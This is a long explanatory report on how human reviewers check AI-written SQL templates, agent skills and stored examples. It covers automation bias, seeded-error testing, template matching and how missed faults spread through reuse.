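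Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. It is also unclear how well results from paid online participants apply to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks that matched their real work. Analysts who care about the revenue figure may therefore have less automation bias for forcing designs to reduce.

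### Giving a reason before the approve button works

Requiring a reason interrupts habitual clicking, but reviewers can still quickly type "looks correct" without checking the query. A useful reason contains a claim that could be false, such as "Net revenue subtracts refunds, and this query reads the refunds table." An analyst who tries to write that sentence about the faulty query will find that the query doesn't read the refunds table.

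Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested similar questions on 214 people who reviewed plans and drafts written by a language model (*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 2026). Three of the five tasks contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan's steps, another had to say how the outcome would change if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

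People who answered the assumption questions accepted significantly fewer faulty outputs than those who answered the what-if questions. But after correcting for multiple comparisons, no group differed significantly from the control group. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking users would have picked the less effective questions.

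Even that ranking is uncertain. In the raw results, the assumption group gave the most accurate feedback and the what-if group the least. A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, reversed the order of all four groups and also which tasks people did better on. Accidentally swapping the codes for right and wrong answers in the second analysis could explain this, although Ghosh and colleagues treat its result as genuine. The trial is therefore weak evidence for or against asking about assumptions.

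If a review screen requires a written explanation for only one decision, that decision should be approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer of the AI's errors when correcting took extra effort. Requiring an explanation only when the analyst rejects a query makes approval the easy option.

### A second reviewer who works independently

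If one analyst catches 60% of faults and a colleague independently catches 60% of the rest, together they catch 84%. If the colleague only confirms the first analyst's conclusions, they still catch 60%, with twice the work.

Hospitals have long faced this problem, because nurses often check each other's work before giving a drug. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% of checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

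In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted errors, staff typically performed only one of the seven steps in a proper double-check. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* linked double-checking to a 30% lower risk of missed doses, but it also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence that two checks are better than one. Most of the studies in that review hadn't established whether the second check was independent, so the poor results may reflect how people carry out double-checks more than what a good one could achieve.

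The nursing review recommends that the second nurse start from the original order and look at the first nurse's check only after completing her own. A second template reviewer could likewise start from the question and the business rule, without seeing the first reviewer's name or comments. The screen should also hide the first reviewer's decision.

Two reviewers who don't confer can still miss the same faults, because some faults are harder to spot than others. Suppose each reviewer catches 90% of the easy faults and 30% of the hard ones, and there are equal numbers of each. Each reviewer then catches 60% of all faults. Together they catch 99% of the easy faults and 51% of the hard ones, or 75% overall, compared with the 84% they would catch if every fault were equally hard to spot.

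The same applies when the second reviewer is a language model. Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that a person and a model may rely on the same incorrect reference material. If the retailer's semantic model wrongly defines net revenue as the sum of order amounts, the analyst and the AI can check the query separately and both approve it. A model may also defer to what another tool has reported. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) examines this in models that audit code for security flaws, and tests whether it helps to make the model commit to an answer first, as in the experiments with people.

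### Breaks, rotation and practice

Short sessions and regular breaks are meant to reduce approval fatigue. They can restore a reviewer's attention only to its level at the start of a session, which was already low for Anthropic's testers. Breaks also don't help an analyst who has forgotten how the retailer's data works.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that supervising AI erodes the skills needed to supervise it, and argue that the design of today's agents contributes to this. Agents produce more material than a person can follow, and users have to supervise them while trying to get their own work done. Mitchell and colleagues call on developers and employers to treat reviewers' needs as at least as important as agents' capabilities.

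Some evidence from medicine fits this argument. Gan and Gan cite a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, in which doctors began using AI to help detect growths called adenomas. Afterward, the share of procedures without AI in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in patients or effort could account for some of the fall.

Mitchell and colleagues propose moving reviewers between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI, and having them regularly do the underlying work unaided. Some professions already require practice. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to stay active, and one who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before resuming. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for reviewers,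 with a minimum amount of unaided checking and periodic tests.

If the analyst writes three of each week's 32 queries herself, and each takes 40 minutes instead of the usual 15, she needs another 75 minutes a week. That raises her utilisation from 80% to more than 92%, so she would need more time or fewer candidates. But writing the queries would give her practice, and comparing them with the AI's versions would provide three independent checks.

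Support for the proposals by Mitchell and colleagues varies:

| Proposal | Cause of failure it addresses | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Record a judgement before seeing the AI's | Automation bias | Experiments, with mixed results |
| Answer a question about the decision, such as what evidence would change it | Automation bias, habituation | Ghosh and colleagues' trial, which is inconclusive |
| Review related work in batches | Habituation, time pressure | Mostly design argument |
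| Take breaks, rotate tasks and share long shifts | Fatigue | Research on attention, but no test on template review |
| Practise without AI | Loss of skill | Observational studies in medicine and aviation |
| Keep people who benefit from approval out of the review, and drop output targets | Incentives | Argument about incentives |
| Track whether reviewers ask for more evidence when stakes rise | Helps detect lapses | A new idea in the paper, untested there |

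Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they reply that explanations depend on the same mental effort that long use of AI wears down. A clearer interface also can't shorten a six-hour session or give a reviewer expertise she lacks.

### Which checks to leave to machines

Part of this effort may be unnecessary, because machines do some checks better, as Anthropic's automated check did in the test with 1,053 people. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Mitchell and colleagues want automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgement. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much judgement the remaining decisions need.

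Software can apply the retailer's refund rule to thousands of queries without becoming less reliable, but finance has to decide whether net revenue should also exclude loyalty credits.

Sending only doubtful cases to human reviewers saves the most work when the software identifies those cases accurately. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one system needed human review for 39.2% of its cases and the other for 29.6%. For 1,000 candidates, that is a difference of 96 reviews, which a company wouldn't have predicted from the accuracy scores.

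Good automated checks can also leave people less able to take over when those checks fail. Gan and Gan model an organisation that decides how much human practice to pay for. With the least informative checker, the organisation detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With the most informative checker, the organisation stops paying for routine practice and detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when it fails.

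These figures come from an illustration with assumed values, and the better checker still leads to fewer missed errors over time, averaging 8.8% compared with 15.0%. The model is most relevant where an automated check can fail without anyone noticing. For example, if the retailer starts recording some refunds in a new table, the old rule will keep passing queries that read only the old table. Gan and Gan suggest regularly testing the checker on new cases, as well as testing the people. Reviewers can also reject more freely while the checker isn't working. In the model, letting false rejections rise from 5% to 20% raises detection from 21.5% to 50.6%.

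### Seeded errors

Airport security officers search X-ray images for weapons and bombs that they rarely see. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Many countries require it, and airports use it both to improve detection and to identify officers who miss too much (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

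Seeding errors applies the same method to templates. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), which proposes a way to test judgement in science, recommends starting with an independently verified answer and introducing one known change. For the retailer, the evaluator could take a correct revenue query and remove the refunds, or let "North" also match "Northeast", and would then know exactly what is wrong.

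The procedure also compares a neutral request with an explicit instruction to look for errors. If the analyst finds the missing refunds only when told to look for errors, she probably needs help paying attention. If she misses them both times, she needs to be told the business rule or given a better display.

Seeds can also improve review by making faults more common. If the software reveals each seed after the decision, reviewers also find out what they missed. In the earlier model of a reviewer who considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, she catches 10% of faults when 1% of queries are faulty. If she adjusts to the higher fault rate, adding five seeds for every 100 real candidates would raise that to about 34%, but it would also raise her false-rejection rate from 0.05% to 0.8%.

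**How many seeds a programme needs.** Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 seeded errors, a catch rate of 60%. If *r* is the observed rate and *n* the number of seeds, one standard formula for a 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is:

[*r* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

| Seeds caught | Observed catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
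| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| 120 of 200 | 60% | 53% to 67% |

The result from 20 seeded faults could come from reviewers who miss most faults or from reviewers who catch more than 75% of them. If they catch 16 of 20 the next quarter, the improvement could easily be luck.

The uncertainty in the catch rate carries over to any estimate of how many faulty candidates were approved. Suppose the same reviewers also rejected 15 real candidates that were faulty. If the catch rate is 60%, there were 25 faulty candidates in total, and 10 are now in use as templates. Across the interval for the catch rate, the number in use ranges from about 4 to 24.

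Collecting more seeds takes time. At one seed for every 20 real candidates and 32 candidates a week, the retailer would need about three months to test 20 seeds and well over two years to test 200. It could pool results from several reviewers, but then it couldn't tell who was missing faults.

The test also has to include sound queries, since an analyst who rejects everything catches every seed. Gan and Gan recommend a measure from signal detection theory that combines both rates:

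*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-rejection rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations. An analyst who catches 60% of faults and rejects 10% of sound queries has a *d′* of about 1.5. A colleague who catches 80% but rejects 40% of sound queries has a *d′* of about 1.1, so she is worse at telling faulty queries from sound ones despite her higher catch rate. In Gan and Gan's example, the standard error of *d′* is about 0.25 with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, so even a test of that size might not distinguish the two analysts.

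**Why seeds must resemble real faults.** A seeded test measures only how well people find the kinds of fault it contains. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, 95% of participants drew up the correct volume of the drug, but only 55% noticed a documented allergy. Suppose the retailer's analyst catches 90% of SQL mistakes and 10% of broken business rules. She would score 74% on a test with 16 SQL mistakes and four broken rules, but would catch only 50% of real faults if they were evenly split between the two kinds.

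Faults found in past templates are therefore a better source of seeds than invented ones. The seeds must also look like ordinary candidates. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that projected threats sometimes look unrealistic, which could make the airport system less effective. If every seed arrives on a Monday without the usual usage count, reviewers will learn to recognize seeds by those signs instead of looking for faults.

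**Seeds must never enter the template store.** In the example with 20 seeds, reviewers approved eight. If those approvals had taken effect, managers would now be getting answers from eight queries that the company had broken on purpose. The software should give each seed a hidden label, block its approval from taking effect, and confirm at the end of the test that no seed has reached the store.

The label also has to keep seeds out of anything that learns from reviews, such as suggestions for the semantic model. The query history needs attention too, because an analyst who runs a seeded query to check it leaves a record, and software that mines the history could later propose the same fault as a real candidate.

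### Comparing the measures of review

Seeding errors takes more effort than counting clicks, so companies may prefer figures they already have. Those figures can reveal some rubber-stamping, but they don't directly measure the share of errors reviewers catch.

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded catch rate | How often reviewers find known kinds of fault | Small samples, unrealistic seeds, kinds of fault that nobody planted |
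| Approval rate | A ceiling on the catch rate, if the share of faulty candidates is known | Careful and random reviewers can have the same rate |
| Time per review | Reviews too short to include a real check | Time spent isn't the same as effective checking |
| Edit rate | How often reviewers change something | Counts cosmetic and harmful edits, and depends on how easy editing is |
| Faults found later | Real faults that reviewers approved | Arrives late and includes only faults somebody noticed |

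Review time is most useful as a minimum. If an analyst approves a revenue query eight seconds after opening it, she can't have compared the result with finance's figure. But a longer review isn't necessarily a better one. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a display that set out a task's requirements and the AI's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, with no meaningful change in accuracy. A manager could have mistaken the shorter review times for carelessness, or the higher confidence for greater accuracy.

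Recording more of what reviewers do doesn't solve this problem. Dissanayake and colleagues tracked eye movements and physiological signals in the coding experiment where confident participants missed hidden errors. They still had to distinguish how closely participants believed they were checking from whether their checks worked.

Faults found after approval have the advantage over planted ones of being real. Their number can be low because review is good or because nobody is looking for them, although retesting stored templates can find some sooner. They are also the best source of new faults to plant, because a reviewer has already missed each one.

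Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for combinations, such as review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise for more complex work. These patterns are reasons to plant some seeds, but they don't prove rubber-stamping, because the AI may have improved. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people will adapt to any measure that becomes a target. An analyst judged on review time can leave the page open while she does something else, and one whose bonus depends on her edit rate can rename a column in every query. Mitchell and colleagues would use missed seeds to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining, which gives reviewers less reason to game the test than a bonus would.

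## How approved templates are matched and reused, and how errors spread

Unlike seeded errors, real faults that reviewers miss enter the template store. The harm they do depends on how the software picks a template for a new question and how it then uses that template.

### Running the approved text or imitating it

Suppose the retailer has fixed its revenue template to subtract refunds, and finance and an analyst have both approved it. A manager then asks, "What was net revenue in the East last month?"

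Software that runs the approved text starts by finding the stored question closest to the manager's. It then works out the values for the blanks ("East" and 1 September 2026), fills them in and sends the otherwise unchanged SQL to the database.

Software that reuses the template as an example also first finds the closest stored question, but it then pastes that question and its SQL into the language model's prompt, next to the manager's question. The model writes a new query, which the database runs.

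The manager gets a figure from SQL that somebody reviewed only when the system runs the approved text. When the model writes from an example, it may keep the subtraction, drop it, or join orders to refunds in a way that counts some orders twice. But writing from an example is more flexible. If the manager asks for net revenue by store, running the approved text won't answer the question, but a model that has seen it has a good chance of writing a query that does. The model may also leave out a fault it recognises in the example.

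An approved query can still give wrong results if the values filled into it are wrong. Databricks warns that Genie can give inaccurate results when a value doesn't match the type set for its blank, such as text where the query expects a date. Template authors can add a comment to each blank describing the values it allows. They can also put the calculation in a registered SQL function, which Genie can call but can't read or change.

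How well a model adapts stored SQL depends on how much has to change. The tests in *MEM-SQL* used 1,600 questions derived from 823 stored queries, and the system answered about 95% of them from its memory of those queries without looking up the database's tables and columns. Across six language models, the average accuracy was:

| What the new question keeps from the stored query | Correct answers |
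|---|---|
| Everything except the wording of the question | 88.2% |
| Everything except values such as a region or year | 77.7% |
| Only definitions, such as which column holds lap times | 68.2% |
| One step of the calculation, with new values in it | 39.7% |
| The way the tables join, with different filters or totals | 31.3% |
| One step of the calculation, inside a new structure | 14.8% |

These groups of questions come from different databases and differ in difficulty, so the amount of change doesn't explain all the gaps. In the top row, the stored SQL was already the right answer to every reworded question, but the system still got 11.8% of them wrong. Sometimes it failed to retrieve what it needed. It also blanks out totals and groupings, as well as values, in the templates it stores, so the model has to write those parts again. For the retailer, those parts could include the subtraction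 of refunds, which is what finance approved.

Stored queries were still useful overall. Average accuracy was 50.0% with them and 37.1% when the models wrote SQL without any history.

### What a trust label covers

A user can't tell from a figure alone whether it came from approved text or an imitation of it, so some products add a label. In chat mode, Genie labels a response a "verified answer" when it uses a registered SQL function or the exact text of a query with blanks. If Genie instead writes a similar query based on the original, the response doesn't get the label.

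Exact text is a sensible test because software can check it by comparing two strings, without relying on a model's output. An earlier guide to the same product, Microsoft's *Add SQL examples and instructions to a Genie Space*, has the same rule, but the label is "Trusted". According to that guide, Genie's response also includes each blank's name and value, so a manager who asked about the East can see if the query ran for the West.

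But the "verified answer" label confirms only that the SQL matches the stored text. The manager's figure is right only if the template is sound, fits her question, and is filled in with the correct values. Nobody has verified the figure itself, which didn't exist until she asked for it. Anyone with permission to edit the Genie agent can add a query that earns the label, so the label's reliability also depends on how carefully the company controls that permission and reviews what editors add. If the original faulty revenue query had been added with marked blanks, it would have produced "verified" answers of $1,000,000.

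### How a question finds its template

The usual way to match questions is to turn each one into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists. For two embeddings **a** and **b**, the software calculates:

cosine similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and decreases as their directions diverge. The software reuses a template only if this similarity exceeds a threshold.

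In *SQLGenie*, Ghosh, Jain and Yenigalla (2025) describe a system of this kind at Amazon. They found that 350 templates accounted for 13,100 of the 14,000 SQL queries they examined, or about 94%. Before comparing questions, SQLGenie replaces names, numbers and codes with a mask, so questions about top influencers aged 18 in San Francisco and aged 30 in Tokyo become identical, with a similarity of 1. If any stored question scores above 0.75, the system adds the closest ones and their SQL to the model's prompt as examples. Otherwise, several models plan, write and criticise a query over multiple rounds.

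On about 2,460 questions with manually verified SQL, this mixture of reuse and reasoning got 81.5% right and took 13.9 seconds per question (14.6 in the paper's text). Full reasoning on every question got 84.6% right and took 48.7 seconds per question. Over 1,000 questions, the mixture would save more than nine and a half hours of processing but give about 31 more wrong answers. The best single model in the comparison, Claude 3.7, got 63.1% right and took 14.4 seconds per question. Models have improved considerably since then, so the trade-off between speed and accuracy may differ today.

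SQLGenie has no approval gate in the sense used here, because its stored examples are "verified" but no person has to approve them. When the system writes a new kind of query, a critic model checks it for errors, and the system stores the query after fixing every error the critic found. If a user complains, the models try again, with no human review. If the critic hadn't been given the retailer's refund rule, it would miss the error in the original revenue query, and the system would store that query and use it as an example for later questions.

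Matching by similarity can also pick the wrong template. Suppose a manager asks, "What was gross revenue in the West last month?", and the retailer has a template only for net revenue. The two questions differ by one word, and masking the region makes them even more similar. If the similarity is 0.95, the software retrieves the net revenue template, which returns $940,000 when gross revenue was $1,000,000. In a product with an exact-text rule, the wrong figure would carry the trust label, even though the reviewers were right to approve the template.

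The original faulty template would have given the right answer here, because a query that doesn't subtract refunds calculates gross revenue. Someone who spot-checked this answer would have trusted the faulty template more.

Raising the threshold doesn't necessarily help. A manager who asks, "How much did we make out West in September once returns came off?" wants exactly what the template calculates, but her wording might score only 0.70. Any threshold low enough to accept her question also accepts the one about gross revenue. Ghosh, Jain and Yenigalla found that accuracy stayed fairly stable as they changed the threshold, while response times rose sharply above 0.75. One possible reason is that SQLGenie's model writes a new query each time and can leave out the subtraction when a user asks for gross revenue, which software that runs the approved text can't do.

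It's safer to tell the software what a template is for. Databricks lets authors attach usage guidance to an example query, so the retailer could write "Use for net revenue only, never for gross revenue." Approving a separate template for gross revenue would help too, since the question would then have a better match. The interface could also show the manager which stored question her answer came from.

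Other false matches are partial. If a manager asks for net revenue per active customer, the revenue template covers net revenue but not active customers. MEM-SQL handles this by splitting a question into requirements and finding the best match for each one. It uses a layer of its memory, such as the whole-query templates, only if the worst of these matches scores above the threshold. For example, with scores of 0.95 for net revenue and 0.40 for active customers, the template would fail a threshold of 0.75.

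Even so, the check missed many gaps. Among questions that combined two kinds of reuse and that the system answered from memory, 51.7% lacked something they needed from at least one layer. The system consulted the database's list of tables and columns for only 2.7% of the combined questions. Another layer often supplied the missing source, but accuracy on these questions was still much lower when something was missing.

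### From one missed fault to many wrong answers

Amazon's figures give a sense of how far a fault that reviewers miss can spread. Suppose a company reviews candidates for 350 templates, and the software then runs the approved text 13,100 times, or about 37 times per template. Suppose also that 10% of candidates are faulty and reviewers reject 3% of the sound ones.

Out of 1,000 candidates, 100 are faulty and 900 are sound. Reviewers who catch 60% of the faulty ones approve the other 40. They also approve 97% of the sound ones, which is 873. That makes 913 approved templates, of which 40, or 4.4%, are faulty. The formula given earlier for the residual error rate produces the same result, and the table applies it to other catch rates:

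| Catch rate | Residual error rate | Faulty templates out of 350 | Wrong answers out of 13,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10% | 35 | 1,310 |
| 13.6% | 9.0% | 32 | 1,180 |
| 60% | 4.4% | 15 | 570 |
| 90% | 1.1% | 4 | 150 |

These numbers are only illustrative. The lowest catch rate comes from Anthropic's test of permission prompts and the 60% is close to the result of Yan's experiment, but neither involved templates. The 10% and 3% are assumptions. The calculation also assumes that faulty templates run as often as sound ones, and that the software runs approved text, which SQLGenie doesn't. If the software also picked the wrong template 3% of the time, a company with a 60% catch rate would get about 380 more wrong answers, and better review of the SQL wouldn't prevent them.

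The number of wrong answers could differ widely from the expected 1,180. If each of the 13,100 answers had an independent 9% chance of being wrong, the total would nearly always fall within about 65 of that figure. But when each template is either right or wrong every time it runs, the total could easily be 400 higher or lower. In practice, some templates are used more than others, which widens the range further.

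Repeated errors may also be harder to notice than scattered ones. Suppose the retailer had no template and the model left out refunds in one answer out of ten. Eventually two managers would bring different figures for the same month to a meeting, $1,000,000 and $940,000, and somebody would ask why. With a faulty template, both managers would have $1,000,000. Last month's figure would be too high by a similar proportion, so the trend would look normal. Templates are used partly to make answers consistent, but that consistency also removes the discrepancies that would reveal a mistake. A trust label gives the managers another reason not to check.

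Running without errors is also weak evidence that a query is correct. In Microsoft's *SQL query generation from natural language* (2026), a test of several question-answering systems, most of the remaining failures were queries that ran but returned the wrong business result. One query added up only five of the eight cost fields it needed, so its total was 46% too low. Storing corrected SQL raised Genie's accuracy in that test from 69.2% to 88.5%, so reuse can remove many errors when the stored queries are correct.

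A repeated error is easier to fix once somebody finds it, because one edit corrects every later run, while scattered errors may each need a separate fix. More people also see a repeated error, and any of them might recognise it. If each use had a 1% chance of exposing the fault, 37 uses would expose it about 31% of the time. That calculation assumes the uses are independent, which they aren't when the same four managers read the figure every month and none of them knows what finance reported.

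### How often expert-checked SQL is wrong

More than the assumed 10% of candidates may be faulty. Researchers test language models on public benchmarks of questions paired with SQL that people have written and checked. Recent audits have found a surprising number of errors in this SQL, even though it has often had more review than a company would give a template.

The most thorough audit is Jin and Zhu's *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), which examined BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow. For BIRD, two people had annotated each question independently and an expert had then reviewed the result. Spider 2.0-Snow has longer queries of the kind that large companies use. An AI agent ran test queries against each database and reported possible errors. Two of the researchers then independently checked every flagged example and looked for similar errors in other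 questions about the same database.

*MCI-SQL* (2026) describes a separate check of BIRD's development set, with individual annotation, cross-review and a final inspection over 15 days. A team at Arcwise had earlier audited part of the same set, and Zhong and colleagues had corrected SQL from the original Spider.

| Audit | What it examined | Examples with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 240 questions from Spider | 61 (25%) |
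| MCI-SQL | BIRD development set, 1,534 questions | 412 (27%) |
| Arcwise | 498 questions from BIRD | 161 (32%) |
| Jin and Zhu | The same 498 questions | 263 (53%) |
| Jin and Zhu | 121 questions from Spider 2.0-Snow | 76 (63%) |

These percentages don't all measure wrong SQL. Jin and Zhu also counted an example as faulty if its question was ambiguous, which was true of 78 of the 263 faulty BIRD examples. At least 185, or 37% of all the BIRD examples audited, therefore had some other error. In a separate random sample of 100 BIRD questions, Jin and Zhu corrected 48 examples and had to change the SQL in 41. The audit used a version of Spider 2.0 from before its team updated the queries in October 2025, so the current error rate may be lower.

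The auditors read the AI's diagnosis before deciding for themselves, which could have made them too ready to agree with it. But they rejected about one in six of its reports on BIRD and one in nine on Spider 2.0-Snow, so they weren't simply accepting whatever it flagged. The audit could also have missed errors, because nobody closely reviewed every example the agent passed.

The most common error was misunderstanding the data, which affected 58% of the faulty examples in each benchmark. Several queries about schools also counted school districts, because the annotators had marked the column that distinguishes the two as not useful. Others joined tables in a way that repeated rows, just as an order with two refunds can appear twice. These mistakes resemble the retailer's because the SQL looks reasonable, and the reviewer needs to know something about the tables to see what's wrong.

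In six of the 100 sampled examples, the existing data did not expose the fault, so Jin and Zhu had to add records that did. One query looked for the slowest lap in a race by sorting the times as text. It failed when the data included a lap of over 11 minutes, because text beginning "11:" sorts before text beginning "2:". A reviewer who ran that query on the existing data would have seen a correct answer.

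A falling correction rate does not necessarily mean that few errors remain. Spider 2.0's creators corrected 45% of the examples in their first round of validation and only 5% in the second, yet Jin and Zhu later found errors in 63% of the examples they could check. Reviewers who find little in a second pass may be looking for the same things as in the first.

An analyst who works with one company's data every day should make fewer errors than annotators who covered 37 subject areas, and she can usually ask someone what a question means. So a company shouldn't expect half of its approved templates to be wrong. But a second review by an expert doesn't guarantee a low error rate, and a company that hasn't measured its own rate has little reason to assume it is 1%.

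Faulty reference queries also distort tests that rely on them. Correcting the errors in the 100 sampled examples raised the CHESS system's measured accuracy from 62% to 81% and moved it from seventh place among 16 systems to joint first, because it had often been right when the reference SQL was wrong. Another system lost credit for two answers that had counted as correct only because they repeated the annotators' mistake. *GBV-SQL* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Spider, with 183 reference errors among the questions its system had supposedly failed and 62 among those it had passed. A company that uses its verified queries to test software can therefore choose the product that best reproduces the errors in those queries.

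### Workflows and skills

Workflow tools mostly reuse earlier work as examples. IBM's Concert Workflows builds automations for IT departments, such as one that finds and closes cloud security groups that use a particular port. When a user describes a task, the software searches for similar earlier workflows and gives them to a language model, along with descriptions of the available actions. A newer version also retrieves short sequences of actions from good workflows that users have built. The result is a new workflow, so approval of the earlier workflows doesn't extend to it.

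*Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation* (Wrenn, Raykov and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions using 29 realistic requests and six models. Depending on the model, 31.5% to 82.8% of workflows were structurally valid in the old version, and 74.1% to 97.8% in the new one. The new version also builds each workflow in stages, so the gain can't be credited to reuse. More importantly, the paper distinguishes valid structure from doing what the user asked; a workflow that closes the wrong port can pass every structural check.

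AI agents also use skills, which are folders of instructions, and sometimes scripts, for doing a type of task. A skill works more like an example than a query with blanks, because the agent reads the instructions and decides how to follow them. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 87 tasks with and without skills that people had selected and reviewed. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, the skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

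For three of those combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills in one session and use them in another:

| Agent and model | Change with curated skills | Change with self-written skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

Li and colleagues found three reasons for the losses. Some agents never opened the skills, some spent effort writing skills when they should have been working on the task, and some skills contained errors stated as fact.

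This comparison doesn't show that human approval adds 26 to 36 points, because the curated and self-written skills differ in who wrote them as well as who checked them. People chose the curated skills from the best quarter of those available, and nobody reviewed the self-written ones. A fair test would put the same AI-written skills through a review and compare the ones that passed with the rest. Li and colleagues also rejected tasks that were solvable without a skill, which makes skills look more useful than they would be on ordinary work. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the agents wrote their skills for a task they could already see and used them at once, rather than building a library for unknown future tasks.

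The size of the loss is also uncertain. According to *SoK* (2026), the first version of SkillsBench showed a loss of only 1.3 points. *Skill∞* (2026) found a loss of 2.6 points for self-written skills on the same benchmark. It also reports that skills improved by an automatic method succeeded 60.7% of the time, compared with 56.4% for human-curated ones. Automatic methods can therefore produce good skills too, at least where a test can check whether a task succeeded, but companies rarely have such a test for a business question like net revenue.

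Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, reanalysed 7,554 of the benchmark's runs. In three tasks, the skill revealed or clarified a detail that the grading depended on but the task description left out, such as which map projection to use. Removing those tasks lowered the average gain in their data from 18.7 to 16.1 points. They also examined claims that some curated skills do harm, and found that skills significantly improved results on 26 tasks and significantly worsened them on none, though with three runs or fewer per condition the test could have missed real damage. One skill, with identical files, appeared to raise success by 38 points in one batch of runs and lower it by 28 in another. A company that approves or withdraws a skill after two or three trial runs may be reacting to chance.

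False matches also affect skills. In *SkillsBench*, agents usually found the right skill, but they chose from a small set. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) made the choice harder by adding irrelevant skills or by having agents search a collection of 34,000. Performance dropped substantially, even though the curated skills were still available. A growing library can therefore make each approved skill less useful unless somebody maintains the descriptions agents use to choose between skills.

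### When answers become new examples

A faulty template does more damage if the system stores the answers it influenced. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied agents that keep a record of finished tasks and retrieve similar ones as examples. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. This helps when the record is right, but an agent that retrieves a wrong record tends to repeat the mistake, and the system may then store the result as another bad example.

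It also means that reuse as an example offers less protection in the gross revenue case than one might hope. The question looks almost identical to the stored one, and agents copy most closely when the two are similar.

Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for what goes into an AI agent's memory. Their agents answered questions about health records by writing code, planned routes for a self-driving car, and identified attacks on a network.

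| What the system stores | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new, only the correct examples it started with | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every result | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results that a language model accepts | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that match the known right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, although the difference was negligible for network attacks. Xiong and colleagues call the best rule human review, but it was a stand-in and no people took part. Software compared each result with the known answer, like a reviewer who never misses a fault. The bottom row is therefore closer to an upper limit on what an approval step can achieve than to an estimate of what real reviewers achieve. Most of the experiments also used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now well out of date.

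A simple model shows how review limits the build-up. Suppose an agent gets 10% of answers wrong when it works from a correct example and 60% wrong when it works from a faulty one. If a share *x* of the stored examples is faulty, then:

share of new answers that are wrong = 0.1(1 − *x*) + 0.6*x* = 0.1 + 0.5*x*

If the system stores every answer, *x* drifts towards the share of new answers that are wrong. The two are equal when *x* = 0.1 + 0.5*x*, which gives *x* = 20%, double the error rate the agent would have without the store.

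If reviewers check each answer before the system stores it and never reject a sound one, the error rate settles at about 18% when they catch 13.6% of faulty answers, 13% when they catch 60%, and just under 11% when they catch 90%. Even a mediocre review removes most of the errors that reuse adds, because each faulty answer it stops would otherwise have produced more. But a review that misses most faulty answers, like the one in Anthropic's test, leaves most of those added errors in place.

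## How rejections and corrections change later behaviour

A reviewer who rejects a faulty answer keeps it out of the store, but the system may repeat the mistake the next time somebody asks. Whether it does depends mostly on where the reviewer's correction goes.

### Where one correction can go

Suppose the retailer's analyst notices that the revenue query ignores refunds and edits the SQL to subtract them. If she only sends the manager the corrected figure of $940,000, the faulty query stays in the template store, and next month's figure will be too high again.

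If the reviewer also replaces the template, every later question that matches it gets the right calculation. But a question about net revenue by store might not match it, and the model could leave refunds out of that calculation.

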